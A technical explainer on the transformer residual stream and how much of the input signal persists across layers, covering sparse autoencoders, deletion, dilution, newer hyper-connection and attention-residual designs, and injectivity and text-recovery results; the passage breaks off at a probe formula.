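# The residual stream as carrier of the input signal, and what this means for decomposing a model's activations

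## The residual stream and the layers that write to it

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, keeps at each position of a text. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The activations halfway up a model therefore contain both what came in with the text, except for anything a layer has cancelled, and what the layers below have computed from it. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often break such activations down into simpler parts called features. Finding a feature at some layer does not show where it came from, because the layer just below may have computed it, or it may have been in the vector since the model took in the text.

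The term "residual stream" comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021), who trace the design to highway networks, LSTMs and the residual networks of computer vision. Others often call the same vectors "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues avoid that word partly because the vector at one position often also carries information about tokens at other positions.

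### From token to prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 blocks and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The embedding is a table with one learned vector per token. GPT-2 looks up the current token's vector and adds a second learned vector for the token's position. The sum is x₀, the first value of the residual stream at that position. Models with rotary attention encode position inside the attention layers instead, so their x₀ depends only on the token.

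The blocks come next, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). "Layer 6" of the residual stream usually means block 6, and some people count the blocks from zero.

An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each head goes through these steps:

- It multiplies the vector at every position by a learned matrix, which gives a short value vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small).
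- It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, by matching a "query" from the current position against a "key" from the other.
- It adds up the value vectors with those weights.
- It multiplies the total by an output matrix, which brings it back to the width of the stream.

Software usually concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and adding the products, so the attention update is itself a sum over heads.

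An MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix widens the input, an activation function (GELU in GPT-2) acts on each of the resulting numbers separately, and a second matrix projects them back down to the width of the stream. The result is the MLP output. The numbers that enter the second matrix are the values of the MLP's neurons, also called MLP hidden activations. Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*, a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2 small, shows that the model has 3,072 of them per MLP.

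After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from these scores.

### The stream as a sum

Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the updates of the attention layers, and m₁, m₂ and so on for those of the MLPs. The residual stream after L blocks is then

x_L = x₀ + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L) + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

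At the end of GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the sum of 25 vectors of width 768: one embedding, 12 attention updates and 12 MLP updates. These terms are not independent. The fifth MLP, for example, computes m₅ as a nonlinear function of everything in the stream at that point, so changing x₀ generally changes every later term too.

Because the unembedding is linear, the logits also split into 25 contributions, up to a common scaling. Elhage and colleagues study the contribution of the token embedding alone, which reaches the logits through the "direct path" that bypasses every layer. This contribution depends only on the current token, so it can capture at most which tokens tend to follow that token. In larger models, it often seems to include pairs that don't follow from any general grammatical rule, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

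### What a layer reads

A layer does not compute directly on the stream. It computes on a normalised copy, and then adds its result to the original. Two equations describe a block, here in the form that *MoRFI* (2026) uses, with plainer names:

x_mid = x_pre + Attention(Norm(x_pre))

x_post = x_mid + MLP(Norm(x_mid))

In GPT-2, Norm stands for layer normalisation. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-2 and all modern language models normalise the input to each layer, whereas the original transformer normalised after each layer and could be unstable in training.

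This normalization largely preserves the additive picture. Elhage and colleagues observe that every step except the division is a fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that can be folded into the layer's own weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so a layer's input is still a sum of the embedding and the earlier updates, scaled by that number. The number differs from token to token, which makes it hard to compare contributions that pass through different layers.

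Some models depart from the two equations. The Gemma 2 models, for example, normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP as well as its input (*Gemma 2*, 2024). The additive formula still holds if a and m stand for the normalised outputs, which are added to the stream.

Two recent language models, described in the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), depart further from the standard design. They use "manifold-constrained hyper-connections", which replace the single stream with several parallel ones, four in Motif 3. At each layer, the streams are mixed by a matrix with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing leaves the total of the streams unchanged, so a version of the additive formula still holds for that total, with a weight on each update. However, each layer reads its own weighted combination of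 the streams rather than the total. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such models, warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Anyone decomposing these models' activations must first choose which stream, or which combination of streams, to analyze.

### Where one can read activations

A site is a place in the network where a researcher reads activations. Six sites in each block of an ordinary single-stream model are relevant here. The table lists them in the order the model computes them. It uses the older hook names from *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of the documentation for TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading activations, except for `mlp.hook_post`, which comes from code that OpenAI released.

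| Site | Content | Width in GPT-2 small | Hook name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before attention | x_pre | 768 | `hook_resid_pre` |
| Attention output | update a | 768 | `hook_attn_out` |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | x_pre + a | 768 | `hook_resid_mid` |
| MLP hidden activations | neuron values | 3,072 | `mlp.hook_post` |
| MLP output | update m | 768 | `hook_mlp_out` |
| Residual stream after the MLP | x_pre + a + m | 768 | `hook_resid_post` |

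Larger models have roughly the same proportions. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports a stream width of 2,304 and 9,216 hidden activations for Gemma 2 2B, and 4,096 and 14,336 for Llama 8B.

Five of the six sites have the same width, so a program that reads the wrong one will run without raising an error. This mistake can happen in TransformerLens because its newer naming scheme lists a single name, `attn.hook_out`, for both the attention output and the residual stream after attention, which are different vectors. The older names distinguish them.

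Published papers also define a site differently. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of features at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They read the residual stream after the MLP, and the MLP output after its normalisation, where it is exactly the update. But they read attention earlier than its update, taking the joined outputs of the heads before the output matrix.

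### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because the model would behave the same if we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it. (The MLP hidden activations are different, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.) It therefore makes sense to look for directions rather than coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space, and people call such a direction a feature.

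The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. The embedding alone has to represent 50,257 tokens in that space, and the 12 MLPs that read from and write to the stream have 36,864 neurons between them, or 48 per dimension. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, which are plentiful in high-dimensional spaces. Because these directions are not exactly orthogonal, they interfere with one another, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others.

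A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a method for recovering such directions. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations collected from the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. They first multiply all activations by one fixed number, so that the average squared length equals the width of the stream. (Unlike layer normalisation, this treats every vector alike.) The encoder then computes an activation for each feature i:

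fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned bias, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ plus a constant vector b_dec:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following loss, averaged over the activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction, which it could otherwise do by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

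The loss does not measure whether a learned direction stands for a concept that the model uses, so Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts.

As a small example, suppose the stream has three dimensions, and take two feature directions of length one, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.28, 0.96, 0). Their dot product is 0.28, so they overlap somewhat. The activation to decompose is x = (3.56, 1.92, 0.30), and b_dec is zero.

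The obvious way to read off a feature is to take the dot product of x with its direction. This gives 3.56 for the first feature and 2.84 for the second, and both are too high, since each includes 0.28 times the other. A trained encoder can correct for the overlap because its vectors need not equal the decoder's. With e₁ = (1, −0.292, 0), e₂ = (0, 1.042, 0) and no bias, the activations come out at 3 and 2, to two decimals. Hence

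x = 3d₁ + 2d₂ + error = (3, 0, 0) + (0.56, 1.92, 0) + (0, 0, 0.30)

The squared error is 0.09, about half a percent of the squared length of x, and the loss is 0.09 + 5λ.

The penalty also makes the SAE learn to understate activations. With λ = 0.1, activations of about 2.96 and 1.96 give a lower loss than the correct 3 and 2. Later designs avoid this. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest activations. JumpReLU SAEs, which Lieberum and colleagues used, set activations below a learned threshold to zero and leave those above it unchanged. Their penalty depends only on the number of active features, so in the example it would be 2λ. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also uses JumpReLU, for the newer Gemma 3 models.

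### State and update

An SAE can take vectors from any site, and what its features describe depends on the site. The residual stream is a state accumulated over all the layers so far, while an MLP output is one change to that state. OpenAI's code for its GPT-2 small SAEs uses the name `resid_post_mlp` for the stream after the MLP and `resid_delta_attn` for the attention output, with "delta" meaning change. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, takes the normalised stream before an MLP as input and learns to predict that MLP's output from a few active features.

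The vector from the example could have arisen in more than one way. Suppose the stream was (3, 0, 0.30) before the MLP, with the first feature already present from the embedding, and the MLP then added (0.56, 1.92, 0), which is 2d₂. In an SAE on the stream after the MLP, both features would be active, with activations 3 and 2. The activations would be the same if the MLP had written both features, or if both had come from the embedding and the MLP had added nothing. An SAE on the MLP output distinguishes these cases, because only the second feature is active in the first case, both are active in the second, and neither is active in the third. However, what an MLP adds need not be new, since the MLP computes its output from the stream and can write another copy of d₁ on top of the one already there.

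## Why the input signal survives from layer to layer, and what weakens it

### Copying by default

In an ordinary transformer, a layer can only add to the residual stream, not replace it. Elhage and colleagues conclude that information stays in the subspace where the model wrote it until another layer deletes it. (A subspace is the set of all vectors that combine a few chosen directions.) A skip connection carries the stream around each layer to the point where the layer's update joins it. This connection has no weights, so training can change what the layers add but not the copying.

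*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this property identity mapping. The formula for the stream at a deep layer includes the stream at any shallower layer as an added term with no multiplier. Layer 30 therefore receives what layer 3 wrote in the same way it receives the embedding. Designers keep skip connections for training, not interpretability, because gradients, the signals from which a network learns, travel back along the same path to the early layers without passing through any weights.

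In a network without skip connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so y = f(x) instead of y = x + f(x). A layer that outputs zero therefore erases the signal, whereas with a skip connection it would leave the stream unchanged. To carry a token's identity through 24 layers without skip connections, every layer has to reproduce it, and their inaccuracies multiply. A component shrinks to 8 percent of its original size if each layer passes on 90 percent of it, and grows almost tenfold if each passes on 110 percent.

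A network without skip connections can learn to pass on the information its task requires, but other information has no particular reason to last. Finding the input at a late layer of such a network would therefore suggest that earlier layers had learned to preserve it, presumably because something later depends on it. In a transformer, the same finding is much weaker evidence of this, because the residual stream would carry the input forward anyway.

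### Running a block backwards

The embedding is a term in the sum, but it may not be recoverable from the sum. The updates depend on the embedding too, so two different inputs could receive updates that bring them to the same total. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition that rules this out for a block y = x + f(x). The block is invertible if f contracts distances, meaning that for some c below 1, the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is always at most c times the distance between x and x′.

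Two different inputs then cannot give the same y. If x and x′ did, x − x′ would equal f(x′) − f(x), so the distance between x and x′ would be at most c times itself. Because c is less than 1, that distance would have to be zero.

Recovering x takes a simple iteration. Start with the guess u₀ = y and compute

uₙ₊₁ = y − f(uₙ)

Each step multiplies the error by at most c. For the scalar function f(x) = 0.5 sin x, c is 0.5, and an input of x = 2 gives y = x + f(x) ≈ 2.455. No simple formula recovers x from y, but the successive guesses 2.455, 2.138, 2.033, 2.007 and 2.001 approach 2. Behrmann and colleagues also bound the error after n steps by cⁿ/(1 − c) times the size of the first step. In this example, the bound after four steps is just under 0.04, and the actual error is about 0.0015.

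An invertible block may still make its input hard to recover. With c = 0.5, a block can halve the distance between two inputs, so 24 such blocks in a row can shrink that distance by a factor of up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The inputs remain distinct in theory, but a computer that stores activations with only a few significant digits may round them to the same values.

Behrmann and colleagues had to enforce their condition during training by rescaling each weight matrix so that it would shrink every vector it multiplied. The resulting image classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones. In their one-dimensional illustration of a standard residual network, the paths of different inputs cross and merge.

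Language model training usually includes no such rescaling. Normalisation also makes the condition harder to meet because it brings all vectors to roughly the same length. Two very short vectors that point in opposite directions end up far apart, and the layer's outputs for them can differ greatly. Attention's update at one position depends on other positions, so x has to stand for the vectors at all positions together. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) uses the same condition to build an invertible form of attention.

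A transformer that fails the condition may still preserve its input, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, f(x) = 3x fails the condition because it triples all distances, but the resulting block, y = x + f(x) = 4x, is invertible.

### Deletion

A layer that adds f(x) = −x to its input x outputs zero for every input, so x cannot be recovered. If the layer adds f(x) = −0.5x instead, it outputs 0.5x, and doubling that gives x back. Ten such layers in a row would shrink x to about a thousandth of its original length but lose no information, apart from rounding error. The next layer would still receive the same input, because normalisation removes uniform scaling.

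A layer in a real model would more likely delete only one direction or a few. To delete a feature's direction, it would read the component along that direction and write its negative. If other features overlap with that one, this also removes part of them. The vector (3.56, 1.92, 0.30) from the earlier example held two features, with strengths 3 and 2. Deleting its component along d₁ removes 3.56, of which 0.56 came from the second feature.

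Normalisation makes exact deletion difficult as well. Suppose a component has size 3 and normalisation divides the stream by 5. The layer receives 0.6 and has to write −3 to delete the component, so its weights must multiply by −5. If normalisation divides by 8 on another token, the layer receives 0.375 from the same component, writes −1.875 and leaves 1.125 behind. It could do better only if the stream also contained some information about the divisor.

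Elhage and colleagues report "hints" that some components clear space in this way. They found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so a neuron that responds to a direction writes the negative of it. They also found attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose combined value and output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, which means the matrix turns certain directions into negative multiples of themselves.

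This evidence from the weights makes deletion plausible, but it does not show how often these neurons and heads act or how much information they leave. For instance, a head that places half its attention on the current token subtracts only half as much of that token's content as it would with full attention. Elhage and colleagues caution that these mechanisms may delete information only in some cases. Clearing a direction at one position also does not affect copies that attention has already moved to other positions.

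Someone decomposing activations can therefore reasonably start by assuming that the input signal persists from layer to layer. However, a particular property of the input may be missing at a given layer, and only measurement can show whether it is.

### Crowding

Elhage and colleagues suggest that models may delete information because space in the stream is scarce. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below therefore contain 100 neurons per stream dimension, and so do the layers above. Information can pass between these two groups only through the stream, which also carries the attention heads' output. Elhage and colleagues call activations like the stream's "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret.

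The crowding may be worse in some parts of the stream than in others. An attention head writes to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. The token embeddings also seem to occupy less of the stream than their number suggests. Elhage and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the embeddings and found that, in models with a wide stream, a fairly small fraction of the dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Part of the remaining space may therefore be free for the layers to use, and what they write may only partly overlap with the embedding.

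Where feature directions overlap, the other active features add error to the reading of any one feature, and a rough calculation shows how much. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√768, or only 0.036. But suppose 100 features with random directions and equal strength are active on the same token. Taking the dot product with one feature's direction then picks up an error from the other 99 of about √(99/768), or 36 percent of the feature's strength. In a stream 4,096 wide, the error falls to about 16 percent.

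Training doesn't necessarily place features at random, and a good encoder can correct for some of the overlap. Unlike deletion, crowding leaves the feature in the sum at full strength but makes it harder to read accurately.

### Dilution

Even without interference, the embedding becomes a smaller part of the stream as layers add to it. GPT-2 small makes 24 updates to the stream. If the embedding and each update had length 1, and all 25 vectors were at right angles to one another, the final stream would have a squared length of 25 and a length of 5. The embedding would account for 1/25 of the squared length, or 4 percent, and its cosine with the stream would be 1/5, or 0.2.

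The dot product of the stream with the embedding's direction is still exactly 1 because the updates add nothing along that direction, even though the input looks nearly gone by these numbers. Normalisation divides every component by 5, including the embedding's, so the embedding stays the same size relative to the others. A later layer can compensate for the division with larger input weights.

The exact recovery depends on the right angles. If the 24 updates had random directions in 768 dimensions, the same dot product would typically be off by about √(24/768), or 0.18, which is small enough that the embedding would still be easy to detect.

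Low similarity between the embedding and a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the input. Because of dilution, a decomposition could also miss the embedding's component completely and still reproduce 96 percent of the squared length in this example, which would count as a success by most reconstruction scores.

In real models, the stream grows with depth. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth as uncontrolled and attributes it to the stream adding every update with the same weight. Each layer's contribution becomes a shrinking share of the total. The researchers compared versions of a language model with 48 billion parameters. In the version with ordinary residual connections, the magnitude of the blocks' outputs rose steadily with depth, according to calwoo's notes on the paper, also titled *Attention Residuals*.

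The notes also derive that if the updates have equal length and are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add up, so the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers. In the toy example above, it reaches 5 after 24 such updates. But calwoo also observes that later layers learn to write longer updates, which preserves their influence on a stream that is already long. The stream must then grow faster than the square root, and the embedding's share shrinks faster than in the example.

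Adding everything into one vector also hides where each part came from. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals (2026)* notes that features from much earlier layers are still present in the sum, but that the network can no longer address them individually. At layer 30, both the network and a researcher reading the stream can only read directions in the total, and cannot retrieve the output of layer 3 on its own.

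### Mixing

So far "the input" has meant the embedding of the current token. Attention makes the term ambiguous, because after the first attention layer the vector at a position can hold information about every token up to that point. In the text "The bank raised its interest rate", x₀ at "rate" encodes only that token (and in some models its position), but a few layers later the stream may also encode that the text is about finance. This information also came from the input, but from earlier tokens.

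The skip connection copies the current token's embedding to late layers in full, but information about the context arrives only through attention heads, which compress it into short value vectors. If a head attends equally to ten tokens, its output contains the average of their value vectors, which is generally not enough to recover all ten. Other heads in the same or later layers may supply the missing information.

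Information about the context that an attention head writes into the stream persists by default, just as the embedding does. Later attention layers can also read the context again from its source, because every earlier token keeps its own stream. The distinction between a token's own information and its context disappears only at the first position, where a model that reads from left to right has no earlier tokens. Everything that later layers add there derives from that one token and its position.

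A claim that the input survives to layer 20 should therefore specify whether one can still identify the current token from the vector, or the tokens before it. The mechanism gives a much stronger reason to expect this for the current token. A feature at layer 20 that represents the topic of the text cannot have come from the current token's embedding alone, but it may have been in the stream since one of the first attention layers.

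### Designs that change the copy path

All of this assumes that the model copies the stream unchanged from layer to layer. Most language models do, but several designs from 2025 and 2026 alter how the stream is copied, and some large models already use them.

Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*, each layer transforms them as follows:

X_new = B X + C F(A X)

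X is a matrix with one stream per row. A combines the streams into a single vector of ordinary width as input to the layer F, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the old streams with one another. An ordinary transformer has a single stream and carries it forward unchanged, so its B is the number 1. In the original hyper-connections, B is an unconstrained learned matrix, so a deep layer receives the embedding multiplied by the product of the B matrices from all earlier layers.

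Xie and colleagues measured how far this product departs from plain copying. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams, summed each row and each column of the product, and took the largest absolute value among these sums. Plain copying would give 1. The measured value peaked at about 3,000, and training became unstable. The result also illustrates what a skip connection contributes, since this model had to learn how to pass the signal on and did not learn to do so faithfully.

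Manifold-constrained hyper-connections partly restore the copying, because each row and column of their matrix B sums to one. In practice, this preserves the total of the streams only approximately. The algorithm alternates between rescaling the columns and the rows, and it stops after 20 rounds, finishing with the rows. This leaves the column sums, which determine whether the total is preserved, slightly off. Xie and colleagues found a gain of at most about 1.6 across many layers. *Motif 3* describes a further change that scales down what the layers write back, so that repeated amplification does not produce extreme activations deep in the network.

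The constraint preserves the total of the streams but not the differences between them. Suppose there are two streams, and at every layer each keeps 80 percent of itself and takes 20 percent from the other. This mixing leaves their total unchanged, but it shrinks the difference between them to 60 percent of its previous size at each layer, so less than 1 percent remains after ten layers. Information stored in the total therefore persists by default, while information stored in the difference fades unless layers renew it or B stops mixing the streams.

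Attention residuals, the proposal of Chen and colleagues, give up the running sum. The model stores the embedding v₀ and the output vᵢ of every layer as separate vectors. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as a weighted average of them:

input = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

The weights α are positive and sum to one. Each layer computes them by taking the dot product of its learned query with a normalised copy of each stored vector, then applying a softmax. The query is fixed after training, but the weights still vary from token to token because the stored vectors do.

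Letting each layer weight the embedding and the earlier updates separately can undo dilution. In the example with 24 orthogonal updates, equal weights give the same direction as the ordinary sum, so the embedding's cosine is again 0.2. If a layer gives the embedding a weight of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the updates, the cosine rises to 0.98. Another layer might give the embedding almost no weight. The embedding remains stored and no layer can overwrite it, but how much of it reaches a particular layer's input depends on the learned weights.

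Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues also propose a version that sums the outputs within groups of layers and stores one vector per group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base (2026)* describes a model that uses this version with groups of four transformer blocks. Kimi states that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses attention residuals. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its weights have been public since July 27, 2026, so outside researchers can decompose its activations.

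In these designs, researchers have to decide what they will treat as the residual stream:

| Design | Models | What one could read in place of the stream | What happens to the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained hyper-connections | Test models of Xie and colleagues | All parallel streams together | Learned matrices may amplify or shrink it |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 | All streams together, their total, or one layer's input | It stays in the total, approximately |
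| Attention residuals | Kimi K3, AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | The stored vectors, or one layer's input | It stays in storage, and each layer weights it anew |

In an ordinary transformer, subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it gives that layer's update. With attention residuals, the inputs to two successive layers can differ greatly even if the first layer wrote almost nothing, because the second may weight the same stored vectors differently. A feature can therefore appear in the input to layer 20, be absent at layer 21 and return at layer 22, even though no layer deleted or recomputed it. To find out what a layer wrote in such a model, one has to read that layer's output directly.

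## How to measure how much of the input a layer still holds

Skip connections carry the embedding to every later layer, but the layers can cancel part of it, crowd it with other features or outgrow it. A claim that a layer "retains the input" may therefore mean any of three things:

- The input is identifiable, so different inputs give different vectors at this layer.
- The input is linearly decodable, so a single linear map can read it from the vector.
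- The input has a large share of the vector, so the part it contributed makes up much of the vector's length.

A layer can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a layer represents "cat" as (1, 1) in some contexts and (−1, −1) in others, and "dog" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each vector belongs to only one token, so the token is identifiable. But no straight line has both "cat" vectors on one side and both "dog" vectors on the other, so no linear map can tell the tokens apart. If the vectors also had a third coordinate, 0.01 for "cat" and −0.01 for "dog", a linear map could read the token from it without error, even though that coordinate would account for only about 1/20,000 of the vector's squared length.

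### Whether two inputs can give the same vector

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two prompts within a transformer language model's context length produce the same residual stream vector at the last position after the last block. This holds if the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and training consists of any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes below 1.

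The proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights θ as the variable. Write r(s; θ) for the last vector that the model computes from s, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide exactly when the weights make h zero. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight, for example, r(s) might be θ² and r(s′) might be 2θ. Then h(θ) = (θ² − 2θ)², which is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 2, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either value.

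The remaining step is to show that h is not zero everywhere, which requires only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues set all blocks to zero, so that the embedding passes through unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only in length, different position vectors separate them. If they differ only at an earlier token, one attention head in the first block attends almost entirely to the first difference and writes information about it to the last position. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the weights at which h is zero for some pair still have zero volume in total.

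Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not move the weights onto the exceptional set. They prove that a gradient step is itself a real-analytic map and cannot send a positive share of the possible starting weights into a set with zero volume.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth activation functions such as GELU. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some collisions are unavoidable. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² different full-length prompts. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values, so many of these prompts must share a vector. Nearly all full-length prompts are gibberish, however, and the theorem does not show how far apart the vectors of ordinary prompts are.

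Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The smallest distances were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
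| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The vectors in the stream get longer with depth, so the growing distances between them do not show that later layers distinguish inputs better. A fair comparison would divide each distance by the typical vector length at that layer. The small distances at the first layer probably come from prompts that end in the same token, because such prompts differ there only by what one attention layer has brought in from the context.

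Two prompts picked at random usually differ in many places, so most of the 5 billion comparisons are easy. In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. That is ten times the number of pairs of tokens in the vocabulary, which implies that they compared only continuations of the same prompt, so only the last token differed. Changing one word several hundred tokens back would be a much harder test of whether the context can be identified from the vector.

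Rounding can produce collisions, depending on what one rounds. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) instead rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models. It found no collisions at 8 bits but some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Anyone who stores activations in a compressed format before training an SAE should check that different inputs still have different activations in that format.

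### Recovering the text

If every prompt has its own vector, one can in principle work back from the vectors to the text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the stream at every position of one layer. In a left-to-right model, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token fixed and finds each later token the same way. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

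SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 small. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens. SipIt took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. In a test with 50 ten-token prompts, it also recovered every token from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trying less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average. The search took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first.

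Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) had less success at first in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They also worked on GPT-2 small, with ten-token prompts and the last layer. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output at that position matches the observed vector, then looks for real tokens near it. With 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9 percent of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts. The larger number of candidates is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the right token was often near the adjusted embedding but not the nearest to it.

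Most of the errors fell on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that these tokens lie in a crowded region of the embedding table, where a small error is enough to reach a neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits have more space around them and caused few errors. SipIt recovered all of the first 100 prompts, so the information about the common words was still present. On the same prompts, the other method reached 73 percent in its weaker setting and 96 percent in its stronger one. A failed recovery is therefore poor evidence that a layer has lost the input, because the search may just have been too narrow.

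Recovery also works on longer texts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that recover prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from a model's internal activations.

SipIt's perfect score shows only that each vector identifies the current token once the earlier tokens are known. When the algorithm reaches position 20, it already has the first 19 tokens and only has to find which of 50,257 possible tokens matches the vector there. To show that this vector also holds the context, one would have to recover the whole prompt from it alone. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

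### Identifiability does not single out the residual stream

The argument behind these results appears to cover MLP outputs too, in which case the results don't show that the residual stream in particular carries the input forward. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that each MLP is real-analytic as one step towards their theorem, so the difference between the MLP outputs for two prompts is also a real-analytic function of the weights. If the outputs differ for one choice of weights, they therefore differ for almost all choices. Their example of weights that separate two prompts doesn't work for MLP outputs, because it sets the MLPs to zero and relies on the skip connection. One can instead let the embedding or an attention head make the two streams differ, as before, and choose MLP weights that respond to this difference. Nikolaou and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about MLP outputs.

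An even simpler argument shows that identifiability is a weak requirement. There are finitely many possible prompts, and by the theorem their stream vectors are all different. If we replace each vector with a single number, a weighted sum of its coordinates with random weights, these numbers are also all different with probability one. One number is therefore enough to identify the entire prompt, provided we can read it to unlimited precision.

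This number does not hold the input in a form that a layer or an SAE could use. Identifiability is therefore the wrong measure for choosing between the stream and an MLP output, because the input is almost certainly identifiable from both. It does show that a probe or an SAE finding no trace of the input in the stream is not enough to conclude, as is common, that the input is gone. The input may still be there in a form that the method cannot read. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), it is an open question how the recoverable signal is arranged in activation space and how it relates to the directions that the model uses for its predictions.

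### Training a probe for the input

To find out whether the input is available in a simple form, researchers train a probe, usually a linear classifier that predicts some property from an activation. For the current token, the probe computes a score for each token in the vocabulary,

score = W x + b

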